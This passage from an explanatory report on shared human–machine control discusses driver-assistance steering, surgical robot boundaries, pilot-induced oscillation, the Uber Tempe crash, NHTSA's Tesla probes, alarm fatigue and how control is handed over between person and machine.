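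The same system therefore made driving better or worse depending on whether its path suited the situation. Linking the guidance to the turn indicator would remove many conflicts, but drivers sometimes forget to signal, and they don't signal before swerving around an obstacle. Tsoi and colleagues instead let the controller switch to a path in the next lane when the driver pushed hard enough and the surroundings allowed it. Abbink and colleagues report that this kept the benefits of lane-keeping and made lane changes comfortable. In most of the studies they reviewed, some participants still fought the guidance at times.

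Guidance can also shut off in the middle of a bend. Suppose the example car is travelling at 30 m/s around a bend with a radius of 900 m, which requires a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², and the controller shuts off after supplying two-thirds of the steering torque. If the driver's own torque stays the same and the sideways acceleration falls in proportion, the car has 0.67 m/s² too little and reaches the lane line in about 1.5 seconds. An attentive driver would feel the wheel go slack and push harder, but one who has used the guidance for months may have learned to apply only a third of the torque.

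Abbink and colleagues expected that feeling the controller's actions would help drivers stay alert and keep their skills, but acknowledged that nobody had proved it. They also noted that most studies compared guidance with manual driving, not with automation, and assumed that the guiding controller was perfect.

### Boundaries in surgery

A surgical robot can use the same kind of force to keep an instrument out of a forbidden region. Engineers call this boundary a virtual fixture. The surgeon moves the instrument freely within the permitted region, but at the boundary the robot pushes back, harder the further the surgeon presses. A fixture can also guide the hand along a path, as lane-keeping does. Abbink and colleagues trace the idea to Louis Rosenberg, who in 1993 tested several artificial surfaces and found that one improved operators' performance by up to 70%.

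Suppose a surgeon holds a bone saw mounted on a robot arm, and the planner has placed the boundary 2 mm short of a ligament. If the boundary resists with 20 N for each millimetre the saw moves past it, a surgeon who pushes with 30 N moves the saw 1.5 mm past the boundary, to within 0.5 mm of the ligament. The planner has to allow for this movement. If the bone has shifted 1 mm toward the saw since the robot measured its position, the same push cuts 0.5 mm into the ligament, even though the robot resisted as planned.

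Some designs address such errors. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) reviews a method by Poignonec and colleagues that adjusts the fixtures over time when they guide the user wrongly, and another by Balachandran and colleagues that returns authority to the person as the robot's camera measurements get worse. Marinho and colleagues used fixtures that guide movement along a path to help surgeons pass a needle more accurately while suturing.

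### How two stable controllers can oscillate together

A person and a controller can make a loop unstable even when they have the same goal, usually because of delay combined with too strong a response. Someone who corrects an error half a second late may still be steering left after the car has passed the centre, which creates a new error on the other side.

Duane McRuer and Ezra Krendel set out the standard mathematics in a handbook for AGARD, NATO's advisory group on aerospace research. In one set of experiments, a trained pilot watched an error on a screen and used a stiff stick to keep it at zero. When the stick set how fast the error changed, the pilot's movements were nearly a scaled copy of the error 0.14 seconds earlier. When the stick set the acceleration, which is harder to control, the delay grew to 0.43 seconds. (Keeping a car in its lane with only a short view of the road is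 close to this second case.)

The pilot behaved differently with each machine but always adjusted so that pilot and machine together had nearly the same form. McRuer and Krendel call this the crossover model:

L(jω) = ω_c·e^(−jωτ)/(jω)

L is the combined response of pilot and machine to an error that oscillates at frequency ω, j is the square root of −1, and τ is the total delay. At the crossover frequency ω_c, the response is as large as the error. A higher ω_c means a stronger response, so the loop corrects disturbances that change faster.

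An oscillation grows if the correction arrives half a cycle late, because it then pushes in the direction the error is already going. The division by jω accounts for a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians, and the delay adds ω_c·τ. The phase margin is what remains before the total reaches half a cycle:

phase margin = π/2 − ω_c·τ

| Crossover frequency (rad/s) | Delay (s) | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|
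| 3 | 0.3 | 38° |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4° |
| 6 | 0.3 | −13° |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 47° |

At 3 rad/s, one oscillation takes about two seconds. With a delay of 0.3 seconds the loop is comfortably stable, but at 0.5 seconds it is barely stable, and any oscillation takes a long time to die out. A teaching slide from MIT OpenCourseWare gives 0.1 to 0.25 seconds as a typical delay for the human pilot, so a total of 0.5 seconds usually includes delays in the machine. The person can compensate by responding half as strongly and accepting slower corrections, as the last row shows.

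Suppose the driver of the example car and the lane-keeping controller, each steering alone, have a crossover frequency of 3 rad/s and a delay of 0.3 seconds. Each then has a phase margin of 38 degrees. If the car adds their commands, the response to every error doubles and the crossover frequency rises to 6 rad/s. The phase margin falls to −13 degrees, and the oscillation grows. Averaging the two commands with equal weights would keep the crossover frequency at 3 rad/s.

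The patient who injected insulin for the biscuits while the pump was also correcting made the same mistake more slowly.

A driver who notices that the car overreacts will normally steer more gently, just as the pilot in the AGARD experiments adjusted to each new machine. The danger is greatest when something changes faster than the person can adjust. According to *Operational basis for crossover model conformance during compensatory tracking*, human delay varies, and people change how they control a machine as they trade performance against mental effort. A margin measured on a calm, practised driver may therefore not hold for a tired one.

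### The Gripen crashes

Aircraft provide the best-documented cases because a pilot's stick commands often pass through flight-control software. The control surfaces on the wings and tail can move only so fast. If the pilot moves the stick faster than that, the surfaces fall behind, which adds delay. The US National Research Council's *Details of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Examples* (1997) describes an attentive pilot flying precisely with a phase margin of 25 degrees. Moving the stick only 10% to 20% further can reduce the margin to zero, which has the same effect as suddenly adding 0.12 seconds of delay.

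On 8 August 1993, a Saab JAS 39 Gripen fighter crashed during a display over Stockholm. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by the Swedish accident investigators Statens haverikommission, describes the final seconds. The pilot was coming out of a slow left turn at about 300 km/h and briefly moved the stick fully to the right. The aircraft rolled about 20 degrees past level, even though the pilot had already reversed the stick. As the pilot corrected this, the nose rose unexpectedly. The pilot pushed the stick forward, and the aircraft began to oscillate in both roll and pitch.

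After two oscillations, the pilot pulled back and the aircraft stalled. The pilot ejected unharmed, and the Gripen hit an island in the city. About 15 people reported injuries, most of them fairly minor, but one woman spent about three weeks in hospital with burns. The investigators blamed deficiencies in the control system for this crash and an earlier one in February 1989 involving the same pilot.

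According to FlightGlobal, extreme stick movements could saturate the aircraft's computers, which, together with the speed limits on the control surfaces, delayed the aircraft's response. Saab's later software included 11 filters that limited stick movements as the surfaces approached their maximum speed, and it removed the delay when the pilot quickly reversed the stick.

Careful testing can miss this kind of problem. *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (National Academies Press) describes tests of an F-14 fighter with a backup control system that moved its tail surfaces at 10 degrees a second instead of 35. The crew practised in-flight refuelling by approaching the tanker in small steps, and the aircraft handled well until it was about 5 feet from the basket at the end of the fuel hose. On contact it began to oscillate so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail,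 banked at 90 degrees.

A later flight with a similar oscillation showed why. The pilot had been holding position relative to the tanker's body to within feet. In the last seconds, the pilot aimed at the basket to within inches, and the stick movements became three times as large. In the crossover model, the pilot had suddenly raised ω_c while the aircraft stayed the same. Letting go of the stick often stops a mild oscillation, because a stable aircraft settles by itself. With a tanker a few feet away or the ground close below, the pilot may not have time to let go.

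### Inferring the person's goal

Many disagreements would disappear if the controller could infer where the person was trying to go. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) divides shared control of this kind into estimating the person's intent, planning a path and blending the commands. It notes that some people, such as those using brain signals to control a robot, can't easily state their goal, so the system has to infer it from their movements.

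A common method starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each, then updates the probabilities as the person acts:

P(goal | movements) ∝ P(movements | goal)·P(goal)

The system computes the best path to the most likely goal and blends the first action on that path with the person's command. It then repeats the calculation with the next movement.

Suppose the controller in the example car has two goals on its list, and assigns a 90% probability to staying in the lane and 10% to moving into the left lane. The driver then steers left, a movement 30 times as likely during a lane change as during lane-keeping. The probability of a lane change rises to 77%, so the controller starts steering left too. This solves the problem with the crate, because the driver and the controller no longer steer in opposite directions.

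But if the driver is only avoiding a pothole, the controller pulls the car toward a lane the driver never meant to enter. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so one goal on the list can look likely even if none is correct. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) proposes a separate measure of how well the most likely goal fits the person's actions. If that fit is poor, the person's weight a increases. When the driver straightens the wheel after the pothole, neither goal fits the movement well, and the controller should give way. The safeguard is sensible, but it can work only after the person has moved enough to show that no listed goal fits.

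*Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) criticises blending for its "predict-then-go" structure, in which assistance depends on first predicting the goal. It describes an alternative, policy shaping, which puts the person and the machine in series. The person's command is one of the controller's inputs, and only the controller's output reaches the robot. A pull to the left then produces a complete plan for passing on the left, not an average of the person's and the machine's commands. But the person loses the direct connection to the actuator. If the controller misinterprets the pull, pulling harder gives it more evidence but does not directly turn the wheels.

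### Learned policies and the current research

Hagenow and colleagues searched three leading robotics publications for work on shared control from 2020 to 2024 and analysed 195 papers. Optimisation was the most common approach, with 41 papers, followed by blending with 32. Inferring the person's goal appeared in 22 papers and virtual fixtures in 14. A paper could count under more than one heading. Only three used large language models, all in 2024.

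The review also covers newer systems built on generative models, which learn from human demonstrations to produce robot movements. Older learning methods worked poorly when people had done the same task in different ways. A generative model can keep those ways as separate options, such as passing on the left or on the right, so a small push from the person can select one. With Inference-Time Policy Steering, a similar method in the review, the user sketches a path, marks a point or nudges the robot, and the system favours matching movements without retraining the model.

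Hagenow and colleagues consider this work immature. They describe the autonomy of generative models as brittle, which limits its use where safety matters, and say that the models still need reliable ways to detect their own uncertainty and request help.

*BlenDAgger* (2026) uses blended actions to retrain a robot. A person corrects the robot while it works, and the robot carries out a blend of the correction and its own planned action. The method needs no list of goals, so it avoids the pothole error. It could still make the crate error, because a bad average would become both the robot's next movement and a training example.

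The evidence from human participants is still limited. Of the 195 papers, 41 had fewer than two participants, which usually meant no formal user study, and the rest had a median of 10 participants. Most experiments lasted less than an hour, which is too short to show whether people come to rely on the assistance or lose the skill to work without it.

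## Supervising an automated system

A supervisor usually has to notice a failure just by watching, whereas a driver who shares the steering with a machine can feel its commands through the wheel. The supervisor has to keep watching, detect a failure, understand it, decide what to do, and act before it causes harm.

A supervisor who gets any one of these five steps wrong misses the failure. If the supervisor gets each step right 97% of the time, and the steps are independent, they will catch 0.97⁵, or 86%, of failures. To catch 99% of failures, the supervisor would have to get each step right 99.8% of the time.

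All five steps also have to fit into the time available. Suppose the example car fails to detect a lorry stopped in its lane, and an attentive driver could see the lorry from 200 m away. Braking takes 64 m, so the driver has 136 m, or about 4.5 seconds, to notice that the car isn't slowing down and press the pedal.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why people supervise machines badly. It deals mainly with control rooms in process plants. Designers who think the operator is unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These tend to be rare and difficult, and the operator no longer gets the practice that would help with them.

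Manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of when and how strongly to act. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may control the process like a beginner, and taking over can then start an oscillation like those in the crossover model. The operator also usually takes over because something has gone wrong, so the task needs more skill than normal.

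The operator also loses what psychologists now call situation awareness, the knowledge of what the plant is doing and where it is heading. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to intervene within seconds doesn't have time to do this.

Bainbridge concludes that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. Bainbridge cites experiments by Norman Mackworth, who asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step.

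An alarm can monitor the system instead of an operator, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge also finds the operator's job contradictory. The plant uses a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, so the operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

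A good controller can hide a failure by compensating for it. Suppose the example patient's infusion set leaks and only two-thirds of the insulin reaches the body. The controller raises the basal rate from 1 unit an hour to 1.5, so the body still gets 1 unit and glucose stays normal. The only sign of the leak is the extra insulin the pump uses. If the leak gets worse, the pump will eventually reach its maximum rate, and glucose will climb. Bainbridge proposes that the automatic system also monitor its variables for unusual changes. Here, it would flag the higher basal rate.

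Other remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Bainbridge rejects making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. If a failure can become dangerous within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge argues that nobody should build the plant. The final irony is that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

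*Ironies of Automation* is mostly argument and doesn't measure how often supervisors miss failures. But Strauch (2017), in a review also called *Ironies of Automation*, concludes that the problems described in the earlier paper remain unresolved despite decades of research and accident investigations.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that specialists too often treat human variability as a liability, even though few of their solutions would work without it. This is a reason to be careful with accident reports, which record the failures people missed but few of those they caught.

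### When a more reliable system could be worse

If people watch less carefully as failures become rarer, a more reliable system could in theory be more dangerous. The rate of uncaught failures is the failure rate multiplied by the share the supervisor misses. The figures below are hypothetical.

| One failure every | Share caught | One uncaught failure every |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 99% | 100,000 hours |
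| 10,000 hours | 99% | 1,000,000 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 90% | 100,000 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 85% | about 67,000 hours |

The system in the last row fails a tenth as often as the one in the first row, but it has more uncaught failures. This can happen only if the share of failures missed rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls, which here means from 1% to over 10%.

This is possible only if the supervisor of the less reliable system is very good. If that supervisor caught 90% of failures instead of 99%, one failure would get through every 10,000 hours. The more reliable system would do equally well unsupervised.

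The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites findings that people detect failures less well in systems that rarely fail. It also cites evidence of inadequate monitoring of automated systems, known as "automation complacency", from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

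One of the experiments it cites, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), had a more qualified result. People with other tasks to do detected far fewer failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied, but people who only had to monitor the automation did well regardless of its reliability.

The reversal is possible but unproven, because none of this shows a tenfold rise in missed failures, and such a rise would be hard to measure. If a car fails once every 10,000 hours, someone who drives it for an hour a day would meet a failure about once every 27 years. Researchers would need about a million hours of driving to observe 100 failures. Laboratory experiments fit several failures into a session, so participants have far more reason to expect one than drivers do.

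The calculation also treats all failures as equally dangerous and equally easy to catch. Engineers may fix the common, obvious failures first, leaving stranger ones that people are slower to understand.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

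| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Hasn't detected the pedestrian | Looks down toward the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches back to "other" and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
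| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

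The operator had put a personal phone in the console, where it streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. The operator told investigators that the glance before the crash was at the tablet used to log events, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time.

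The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 m from the pedestrian, and streetlights lit the road. The NTSB calculated that the operator then had 1.9 seconds to start braking hard. This estimate seems cautious, because it appears to subtract the full stopping time from the time to impact, although a car covers less ground while braking. At 71 km/h, with the braking that police measured at the site, the car needed about 21 m to stop, which left the operator about 2.7 seconds to start braking.

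Uber's design choices determined what would happen if the operator wasn't watching. Each time the system changed the pedestrian's classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. It also didn't include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's likely goals. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for pedestrians crossing this way, and operators said they encountered them routinely.

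Uber delayed emergency braking by one second because it was worried about false alarms. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator to the emergency. If the system then calculated that its permitted braking couldn't prevent the crash, it slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

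The limits on braking were more important than the delay. The system could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² per second. If it had braked within those limits from the moment it recognised the emergency, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 56 km/h. If the brakes had instead reached their full measured force after 0.2 seconds, the speed at impact would have been about 23 km/h. (Both figures assume that the braking force acts as specified and that the pedestrian stays in the car's path.)

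The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but the design switched both off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the radars might interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the car's own system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. In a separate track test, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed sharply before hitting it.

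The NTSB found that the car's automatic emergency braking was deactivated automatically, and that Volvo had enabled Uber to design the car this way. Some accounts blame the operator instead. In their paper on personalised models, Ngabonziza and colleagues write that the backup driver had not configured the car for automatic emergency braking, and attribute this claim to the NTSB.

Uber had also weakened its supervision of the operators. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator had to monitor the road and log events on the tablet. Supervisors rarely watched video from the operator-facing cameras, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. Uber had given the operator a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

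The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The operator was streaming a show, which is different from the involuntary loss of attention that Mackworth measured, so the crash is weak evidence about how long a willing person can stay alert. It is much stronger evidence that a company can't rely on operators to watch the road without checking that they do.

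When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had put two operators back in each car and added a camera that alerted an operator who looked away for several seconds. Its system no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber had also resolved the technical conflict with Volvo's system by changing the frequency of its radars and working with Volvo on brake priority, so Volvo's system could stay on.

### NHTSA's findings on Tesla

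Tesla sells two systems that the driver has to supervise constantly: Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Autopilot in August 2021. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) explains that Teslas with Autopilot engaged had repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles.

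The investigation covered 956 crashes. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that investigators set aside more than half, for example because of insufficient data or because Autopilot wasn't in use, which left 467. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time to respond to, according to the category description that InsideEVs quotes. NHTSA identified at least 13 crashes that killed one or more people.

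NHTSA concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" didn't suit how freely drivers could use Autopilot. In its closing summary, it stated that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient, in certain circumstances, for a system that needs constant supervision.

These figures show that in many of the crashes, the driver failed to watch or respond when there was still time to do so. They don't show whether driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it, because that would require knowing how far people drove each way in similar conditions.

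Tesla recalled its cars with Autopilot in December 2023, although it disagreed with NHTSA. The remedy added controls and alerts to encourage drivers to pay attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that 2,002,587 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars had received the remedy by July 2025.

It is less clear how well the remedy worked. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, tested a Tesla with its interior camera covered and the driver resting one hand on the steering wheel. Quartz reports that the car neither restricted Autopilot nor warned the driver to pay attention. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it opened another to assess the remedy.

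In October 2025, NHTSA also opened an investigation into FSD, covering 2.88 million cars, after reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that NHTSA was examining 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, cars using FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

NHTSA opened a separate investigation concerning poor visibility, such as sun glare or fog, in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that it covers 3,203,754 cars. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports nine incidents, one of them fatal, and six more that are possibly related.

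In several of the crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis indicated that a software update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it at the time.

The visibility investigation is about whether FSD detects when visibility is too poor for its cameras and warns the driver in time. A driver who hasn't noticed that the cameras are failing may be relying on that warning. In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA was still seeking more information on this question.

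### Crash rates and driver monitoring

In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported on Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond what other crash-avoidance features already did.

Automatic emergency braking has a much clearer benefit. IIHS research has found that it roughly halves the rate at which cars run into the vehicle in front when combined with a collision warning. It fits Bainbridge's advice to automate the response to fast failures, because it works even if the driver isn't paying attention.

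The comparison for partial automation is limited because the data show which cars had the system but generally not whether it was on when they crashed. Drivers also use these systems mainly on motorways, where crashes are less frequent, so a modest benefit or harm could be hard to detect.

Drivers seem to become less attentive as they gain experience with an automated system. In a month-long study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. The study had only 20 participants, half of whom drove a car without Pilot Assist.

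Driver monitoring is meant to prevent this. Many cars rely on a torque sensor in the steering, which drivers of older Teslas could trick by jamming an orange into the wheel, according to InsideEVs. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to trick, but it can't show whether the driver is thinking about the road, just as Bainbridge's logbook couldn't show whether the operator had taken in the numbers.

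In March 2024, IIHS rated 14 partial automation systems on safeguards such as driver monitoring, attention reminders and emergency procedures. It rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. These ratings compare designs and don't measure how many crashes each one prevents.

UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, sets driver attention rules for driver assistance systems in countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. Under the original version, the car must prompt a driver who has taken their hands off the wheel or looked away from the road for more than five seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must escalate its warnings and eventually stop.

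The example car covers 150 m in five seconds and could drift out of its lane long before the prompt.

In the last three minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator looked down 23 times. Only seven of the glances lasted three seconds or more, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds, so a five-second limit would have missed at least 16 of them. The final glance began six seconds before impact, so a prompt after five seconds would have come just as the operator was looking up anyway. But the 26.5-second glance earlier in the trip would have triggered a prompt in time to warn the operator, and perhaps a supervisor, about the phone.

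### Anaesthetists and hospital alarms

Closed-loop anaesthesia is structured much like automated insulin delivery. Electrodes on the forehead record brain activity, a monitor converts it into an index of how deeply unconscious the patient is, and a controller adjusts the anaesthetic flow to keep the index near a target. An anaesthetist chooses the target, watches the patient and can take over.

*A Multicenter Evaluation of a Closed-Loop Anesthesia Delivery System* (Puri et al., 2016) reports a randomised trial comparing automatic and manual control of anesthesia. The bispectral index stayed within 10 points of its target about 81% of the time under automatic control and 55% under manual control. *Clinical Performance and Safety of Closed-Loop Systems* (Brogi et al., 2017), a review of randomised trials, also found that automatic control kept patients within the desired range for longer.

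These trials show that the controller does its routine work well, but they don't show how well anaesthetists catch its failures. An anaesthetist supervised every patient, and the trials were too small to include many serious failures. The index is also only an indirect measure of what matters to the patient, such as a safe operation and a good recovery.

Anaesthetists and nurses rely on alarms for much of their monitoring. When most alarms are false or need no action, staff start to ignore them or respond slowly, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

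*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms in five intensive care units over 31 days. Of the 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms that the researchers checked, 89% were false. In a children's hospital, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) found that the more alarms nurses had received that needed no action, the more slowly they responded. Their study was observational, so busier shifts may explain part of the delay.

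Lying on a glucose sensor at night can make it read too low and set off a false alarm. If nine out of ten night alarms are false, a pump user may start silencing them half asleep, including the real one. Making the alarm less sensitive would reduce false alarms but delay or prevent some alarms for real lows. Uber faced the same trade-off when it delayed emergency braking.

An anaesthetist with one patient has several advantages over a driver on a routine commute in supervising automation. The anaesthetist is usually doing other work for the same patient, such as managing breathing and blood pressure, which gives them reasons to keep checking the monitors. Bainbridge observed that manual operators notice abnormal changes in the variables they use for their own control tasks. A driver supervising a car on a commute may have almost nothing to do and can easily be distracted by a phone.

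If the brain-activity monitor fails, the anaesthetist may still notice the problem from the patient's heart rate, blood pressure or movement. Anaesthetists have trained for years and still give many anaesthetics by hand, so they don't rely on the automatic system's occasional failures for practice. Depth of anaesthesia also usually changes over tens of seconds or minutes, which gives them more time to act than a driver has.

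Being a professional doesn't guarantee that someone will supervise an automated system well. The Uber operator had completed at least three weeks of training, had only one car to watch and was on a route they had driven 73 times with the system on. But the operator had no continuous task and little chance that anyone would check the video, and a dangerous situation could develop within a few seconds.

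## Override and the return of control

After a supervisor notices a failure, control still has to pass from the machine to the person, and it usually passes back later. The system must detect that someone is taking over, and the person and the system each need information about what the other was doing.

### Modes and the events between them

In the equations for the hybrid loop, the mode m is either 1 or 0. Most real systems have more modes, which fall into four groups:

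- In manual mode, the person does the whole task.
- In assisted mode, the machine does part of the task, or does all of it while the person supervises constantly.
- In automatic mode, the machine does the whole task and the person doesn't have to watch.
- In a safe stop, the machine brings the plant to the least dangerous state it can reach and keeps it there.

In the table below, each row is the present mode, each column is the next mode, and each cell contains the event that causes the change.

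| From | To manual | To assisted | To automatic | To safe stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manual** | – | Person switches assistance on | Person switches automatic control on, and conditions allow it | Person triggers an emergency stop |
| **Assisted** | Person switches assistance off or overpowers it | – | Person switches automatic control on, and conditions allow it | Person ignores repeated warnings |
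| **Automatic** | Person takes over, with or without a request | Machine gives up part of the task | – | Nobody answers a takeover request, or a severe failure occurs |
| **Safe stop** | Person takes over during or after the stop | – | – | – |

A temporary override is not in the table because it doesn't change the mode. The person's command prevails only while they apply it. For example, a driver using cruise control can press the accelerator to pass a lorry, and the car returns to its set speed when they release it.

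After a full disengagement, automatic control stays off until someone switches it on again, as when a driver cancels cruise control by braking. An emergency stop brings the plant to a safe stop, so the person doesn't need to control it well. In a requested handover, the machine starts the handover and stays in control until the person takes over or the time runs out.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that drive themselves on motorways, uses "override" more narrowly to mean a driver input that takes priority while the system is still active. Switching the system off is called "deactivation" and has its own rules.

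For the example patient, the algorithm adjusts the basal rate in automatic mode. In manual mode, the pump delivers a preset basal rate and any boluses the patient orders. In assisted mode, the pump runs at the preset rate but still withholds insulin before a predicted low.

An insulin pump cannot safely stay stopped for long. Suspending delivery helps prevent low glucose, but a person who makes no insulin will develop high glucose and ketones if the suspension lasts many hours. Delivering insulin at the preset basal rate is usually the least dangerous long-term state. A car can stop more safely, although one stopped in a motorway lane could still be hit from behind.

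### How a car recognises an override

A car detects an override from the pedals and the torque on the steering wheel. The brake pedal gives the clearer signal because drivers don't usually rest a foot on it. Hands on the steering wheel always apply some torque, and potholes or an accidental bump from a forearm can too, so the car needs a threshold for how much torque the driver must apply, and for how long.

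Suppose the example car returns full control once the driver has applied more than 3 N·m to the steering wheel for 0.3 seconds. A pothole that jerks the wheel for 0.1 seconds doesn't trigger an override, nor does a forearm that applies 2 N·m. A driver who swerves with 8 N·m gets full control after 0.3 seconds, by which time the car has travelled 9 m.

Changing a single threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. If the designers lower the threshold to 1.5 N·m, the forearm will accidentally switch off the steering assistance. If they require 6 N·m for 0.5 seconds, accidental takeovers become rarer, but the swerving driver travels 15 m before getting full control, and a driver who can apply only 5 N·m never gets it.

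More information about the driver can reduce both. When the driver of the example car leaned on the wheel while reaching for a bottle, a camera could have shown that the driver was looking at the back seat. Regulation 157 requires the steering threshold to include a force and a duration, and to vary with signs of attention such as looking at the road or the mirrors.

The regulation also guards against leaving a car with nobody steering. If a driver brakes harder than the system does, the car slows as the driver wants. But if the driver isn't holding the wheel, the system stays on, keeps steering and prompts the driver to take over. Only a driver who is holding the wheel can deactivate the system with the pedals. The off switch must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press, and the car must make sure that the driver is in control of the steering when the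 system switches off.

The system may also reduce or suppress a driver's input if it would cause an imminent collision.

### What has to pass with control

Whoever takes over needs to know the state of the plant, which actions are still taking effect, and what the previous controller had learned.

| | Example car | Example patient |
|---|---|---|
| **State of the plant** | Speed, position in the lane, nearby vehicles | Glucose and its trend, food still in the gut |
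| **Pending actions** | A half-finished lane change | Insulin on board, a partly delivered bolus |
| **Controller's memory** | The steady torque needed against a crosswind | A recent rise in the amount of insulin the patient needs |

With insulin, pending actions are the most dangerous of these to overlook. Suppose the example patient suspends the pump with a glucose of 110 mg/dL and 4 units of insulin on board. Those 4 units can still lower glucose by up to 180 mg/dL, though food in the gut would offset some of the fall. With no food in the gut, the patient needs about 40 g of carbohydrate.

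Withholding basal insulin offsets the fall only slowly, so suspending the pump stops new insulin without undoing the doses it has already delivered.

A patient with 4 units of surplus insulin suspends the pump at 11 pm, eats 40 g of carbohydrate and falls asleep. The carbohydrate offsets the surplus, but by 7 am the pump has also withheld 8 units, which would eventually raise glucose by 360 mg/dL. A time limit on the suspension would prevent this, provided the pump then resumes automatic control.

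A car's momentum also carries over when the driver takes control, but the driver can cancel it within seconds by braking or steering.

### Integrator wind-up and bumpless transfer

The error a controller has accumulated can also cause trouble when control returns to the machine. Many controllers add up the error over time to correct a small but persistent one, such as a loss of speed on a long hill. In a proportional-integral-derivative controller, this sum is the integral term.

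If the controller keeps summing error after a person takes control, the sum will include error that the controller's own commands could not correct. Engineers call this integrator wind-up. It can also happen in automatic mode if the actuator is at its limit.

Suppose the example car's cruise control computes the acceleration

a = 0.2·e + 0.01·S

where e is the target speed minus the actual speed, and S is the sum of e over time. The target is 30 m/s, but the driver takes over and follows a lorry at 25 m/s for 30 seconds. The error is 5 m/s throughout, so S grows from 0 to 150 m.

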